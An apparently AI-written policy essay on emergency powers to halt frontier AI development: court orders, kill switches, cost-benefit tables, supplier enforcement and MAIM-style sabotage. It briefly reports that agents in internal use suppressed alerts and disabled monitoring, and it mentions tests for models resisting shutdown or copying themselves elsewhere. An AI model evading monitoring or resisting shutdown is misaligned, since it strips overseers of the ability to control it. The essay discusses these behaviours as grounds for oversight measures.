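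Uthmeier argued that OpenAI had practically asked for such an order. Sam Altman had publicly supported a slower pace, and Engadget's *Florida AG requests emergency order to stop OpenAI model development* (2026) quotes the brief's claim that AI leaders "have asked the government to tie them to the mast". The claim overstates Altman's position, because he had mainly agreed to a slowdown that rivals would join. In Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Faces Court Bid To Freeze ChatGPT Development*, OpenAI replies that it wants policies for the entire industry. It had also paused training of its most capable models three days before the motion, so an order would have had little effect on it at first, but OpenAI would no longer have decided alone when to resume.

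A judge may find that the requested halt doesn't fit the case very well. Uthmeier's original lawsuit, filed in June, is largely about harm to ChatGPT users, and a ban on developing any new model goes well beyond keeping the product away from children. FOX 13's *Florida attorney general asks judge to halt new OpenAI model development* reported that the judge had yet to rule, and no ruling has become public since.

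Two days after California sued, Governor Gavin Newsom presented recommendations that would let the state halt an AI model without first going to court. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, officials could do so immediately if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk that people would lose control of the model. The developer could ask a court to suspend the order, but would have to obey in the meantime. Officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removed the threat, lift it when the danger passed, and investigate afterwards.

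The plan makes developers first responsible for containing a dangerous model. They would prepare shutdown procedures with their cloud providers for both training runs and models already in use, and independent specialists would test the procedures. Al Bayan's *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات* says the tests would check whether a model could resist being switched off or copy parts of itself to other servers. Such tests are needed. In October, OpenAI reported that agents in internal use had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, according to the Associated Press. The plan also acknowledges that the state would struggle to stop a model already running on independent servers elsewhere.

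Several recommendations address the slow parts of the OpenAI case. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* lists a 48-hour deadline for reporting critical incidents, down from 15 days, and a duty to disclose how much computation a developer uses to automate AI research. The state could also limit the use of AI to design AI. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) describes this as a power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which a model designs its own successor without human input. It is the only power in these schemes aimed directly at an intelligence explosion.

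None of this is law yet. Legislators could start work on bills from 7 December, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on reporting and shutdown powers. In 2024, Newsom vetoed a bill with a shutdown requirement, so the incidents of 2026 have at least changed his position.

### The price of acting faster

A temporary order based on limited evidence saves the most time. If officials in the earlier example could decide in two days instead of ten, they would have 26 days to detect the 29-day run instead of 18. If each weekly inspection detects the run half the time, the chance of detecting it in time would then be about 92% instead of 82%.

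Quick orders to stop will sometimes be wrong. In May 2011, during a deadly outbreak of *E. coli*, officials in Hamburg blamed Spanish cucumbers. The source was sprouts grown in Germany. Spanish growers estimated their losses at €200 million a week, and the EU later paid farmers across Europe more than €200 million in compensation. But the officials had a reasonable suspicion and people were dying, so a rule against acting on limited evidence could also have done harm.

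Suppose a warning has probability *p* of being correct, a halt would prevent harm worth *H* if it is, and halting an innocent project costs *C*. On average, the halt is worthwhile when

p × H > (1 − p) × C

Leaving 100,000 chips idle costs $4.8 million a day at the rent assumed earlier of $2 per chip per hour. Shutting down every service of a company with annual revenue of $47 billion costs about $129 million a day. The table compares ten-day halts and leaves out harm to customers and any advantage rivals gain.

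| Illustration: ten-day halt | Cost if the warning is false | Harm needed to justify it if 5% likely to be correct | Harm needed if 1% likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| One training run on 100,000 chips | $48 million | $0.9 billion | $4.8 billion |
| All of the company's services | $1.3 billion | $24 billion | $127 billion |

SB 53 classes more than $1 billion in damage from a single incident as catastrophic. Even a 5% chance of preventing that much harm would justify pausing one training run for ten days, but it would be far from enough to justify closing the whole company. California's least-restrictive rule therefore makes financial sense and is fair to developers. An order to halt a project should expire unless a judge renews it. Federal courts limit restraining orders issued without hearing the other side to 14 days in most cases. A fund to compensate developers for mistaken halts would make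 judges and officials less reluctant to act.

Automatic triggers save time because nobody has to decide whether to act. A law could require a run to pause when it exceeds its licensed amount of computation or when a monitoring device stops reporting. OpenAI's 30-minute target for its own on-call staff follows similar logic.

A badly chosen trigger for automatic halts could do a lot of damage. In January 2016 China introduced an automatic halt to share trading after steep falls. The rule closed the market twice within four days, partly because traders rushed to sell before it took effect, and regulators then suspended it. An AI trigger could cause frequent interruptions. The power-reading test described earlier would raise about 182 false alarms a year across 500 sites, and if each stopped 100,000 chips for a day, the idle time would cost roughly $880 million a year. Automatic halts are better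 reserved for events that seldom happen by accident, and a noisy measurement should prompt a site inspection instead.

If a developer ignores an order, its suppliers may be able to enforce it. A cloud provider can suspend a customer's account in minutes, and a utility can disconnect a building. In July 2025 Microsoft cut off services to Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner, after the EU sanctioned the company. It restored them about a week later, after Nayara went to court in Delhi. Microsoft acted quickly, but it disrupted a refinery in a country that had not adopted the sanctions. Legislators should therefore require suppliers to wait for a verified official order and protect them from lawsuits if they obey it. This method would not work against a developer that owns its chips and generates its own power, as xAI did with its turbines in Memphis.

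A developer can also gain time by refusing to let inspectors in. Normally the state has to show that a run is illegal, so a guilty company benefits from withholding evidence. Changing the burden of proof would help. A law could presume that a run is forbidden when the developer refuses access to a site, meter or log that it has a duty to open, and keep the run paused until the developer gives access. A threat to withhold approval worked on Volkswagen because the company would have lost sales by staying silent.

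One proposed ballot measure in California would have gone further. According to the California Legislative Analyst's Office, a new commission would issue annual certifications to AI companies and could, in limited circumstances, delay an expansion of a model's capabilities. Companies would have to justify their safeguards before any violation. This would avoid much of the delay of a lawsuit, but a cautious commission might block good projects indefinitely, because nobody can prove that a model will never do harm. A presumption that applies only when a developer refuses access is narrower, and an honest company can end it by granting access. Developers would still need protection for trade secrets, or inspectors could use the threat of a halt to demand anything they wanted.

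Once the facts are clear, a court can let the project resume, attach conditions or impose a permanent remedy. American regulators have occasionally required companies to delete models. In 2021, for example, the FTC made the photo company Everalbum delete facial recognition models built with improperly obtained pictures. Deletion would be a serious penalty for a frontier developer, but it cannot be undone and may miss hidden copies, so a court should order it only after the full hearing.

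### Projects in other countries

None of these orders would bind a foreign developer with no staff or property in the country. Governments can still impose sanctions, which banks and cloud providers in their own countries must follow at once. That could stop a foreign company that trains its models on chips rented from an American provider. Export controls act more slowly because they block future shipments but don't take away the chips a project already has. A project with 100,000 chips can finish the 29-day run even if the United States bans further sales.

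Sanctions and export controls can also harm parties that have done nothing wrong. A government can usually reverse a mistaken sanction, but customers may already have moved to other suppliers. Broad export controls give the targeted country a strong reason to build its own chip industry, which would leave foreign inspectors with fewer sales records to examine.

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that a state would sabotage a rival's bid for superintelligence, because it would see the project as a threat to its survival whether the rival kept control of the system or lost it. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with nuclear deterrence, and think it already roughly describes relations between the leading AI powers.

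Hendrycks and his co-authors describe how a state could stop a rival's AI project. It could start with espionage and covert interference, such as having an insider spoil a training run, then attack a data centre's power supply or cooling through computer networks, and finally bomb the building. The threat is supposed to discourage the rival from starting the project. To keep the standoff stable, they propose that states explain in advance how they would escalate, build large data centres away from cities, and allow inspections that show nobody is close to a breakthrough.

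Sabotage does not depend on a rival's courts or consent, and large data centres are fragile. Physical sabotage has delayed secret projects before. The Stuxnet computer worm destroyed about a thousand centrifuges at Natanz around 2009 and 2010, although Iran replaced them and later installed many more. Sabotage would probably give other governments time to negotiate, but attacking a data centre achieves little once someone has copied the finished model elsewhere.

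The attacker therefore has to strike within the response window, using intelligence that Arnold doubts states can get. If a government attacks five sites, each time 80% sure that the site is running a forbidden project, and its errors are independent, the chance that at least one target is innocent is 1 − 0.8^5, or 67%. In 1998 the United States destroyed a pharmaceutical factory in Sudan, accusing it of making an ingredient for nerve gas, but the evidence never convinced many outside experts. Five years later it invaded Iraq, partly because Saddam Hussein's government had not proved that it had given up its forbidden weapons. It found no stockpiles. Placing the burden of proof on a state that refuses access is much more dangerous than placing it on a company, because no court can correct a mistake before the attack.

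A rival that expected sabotage might hide its chips, spread them over many sites or hurry to finish. Iraq's secret enrichment programme began after Israel bombed Osirak. A nuclear-armed state whose data centre had just lost power could not easily tell whether this was a limited warning or the start of a war. Covert interference with a training run carries less risk of retaliation than bombing, but a developer that mistakes it for a software fault will repair the damage and carry on, unaware that it has been warned. Sanctions and a refusal to supply more chips are weaker, but a government can announce them, explain what the rival must do to end them, and withdraw them if it was wrong.
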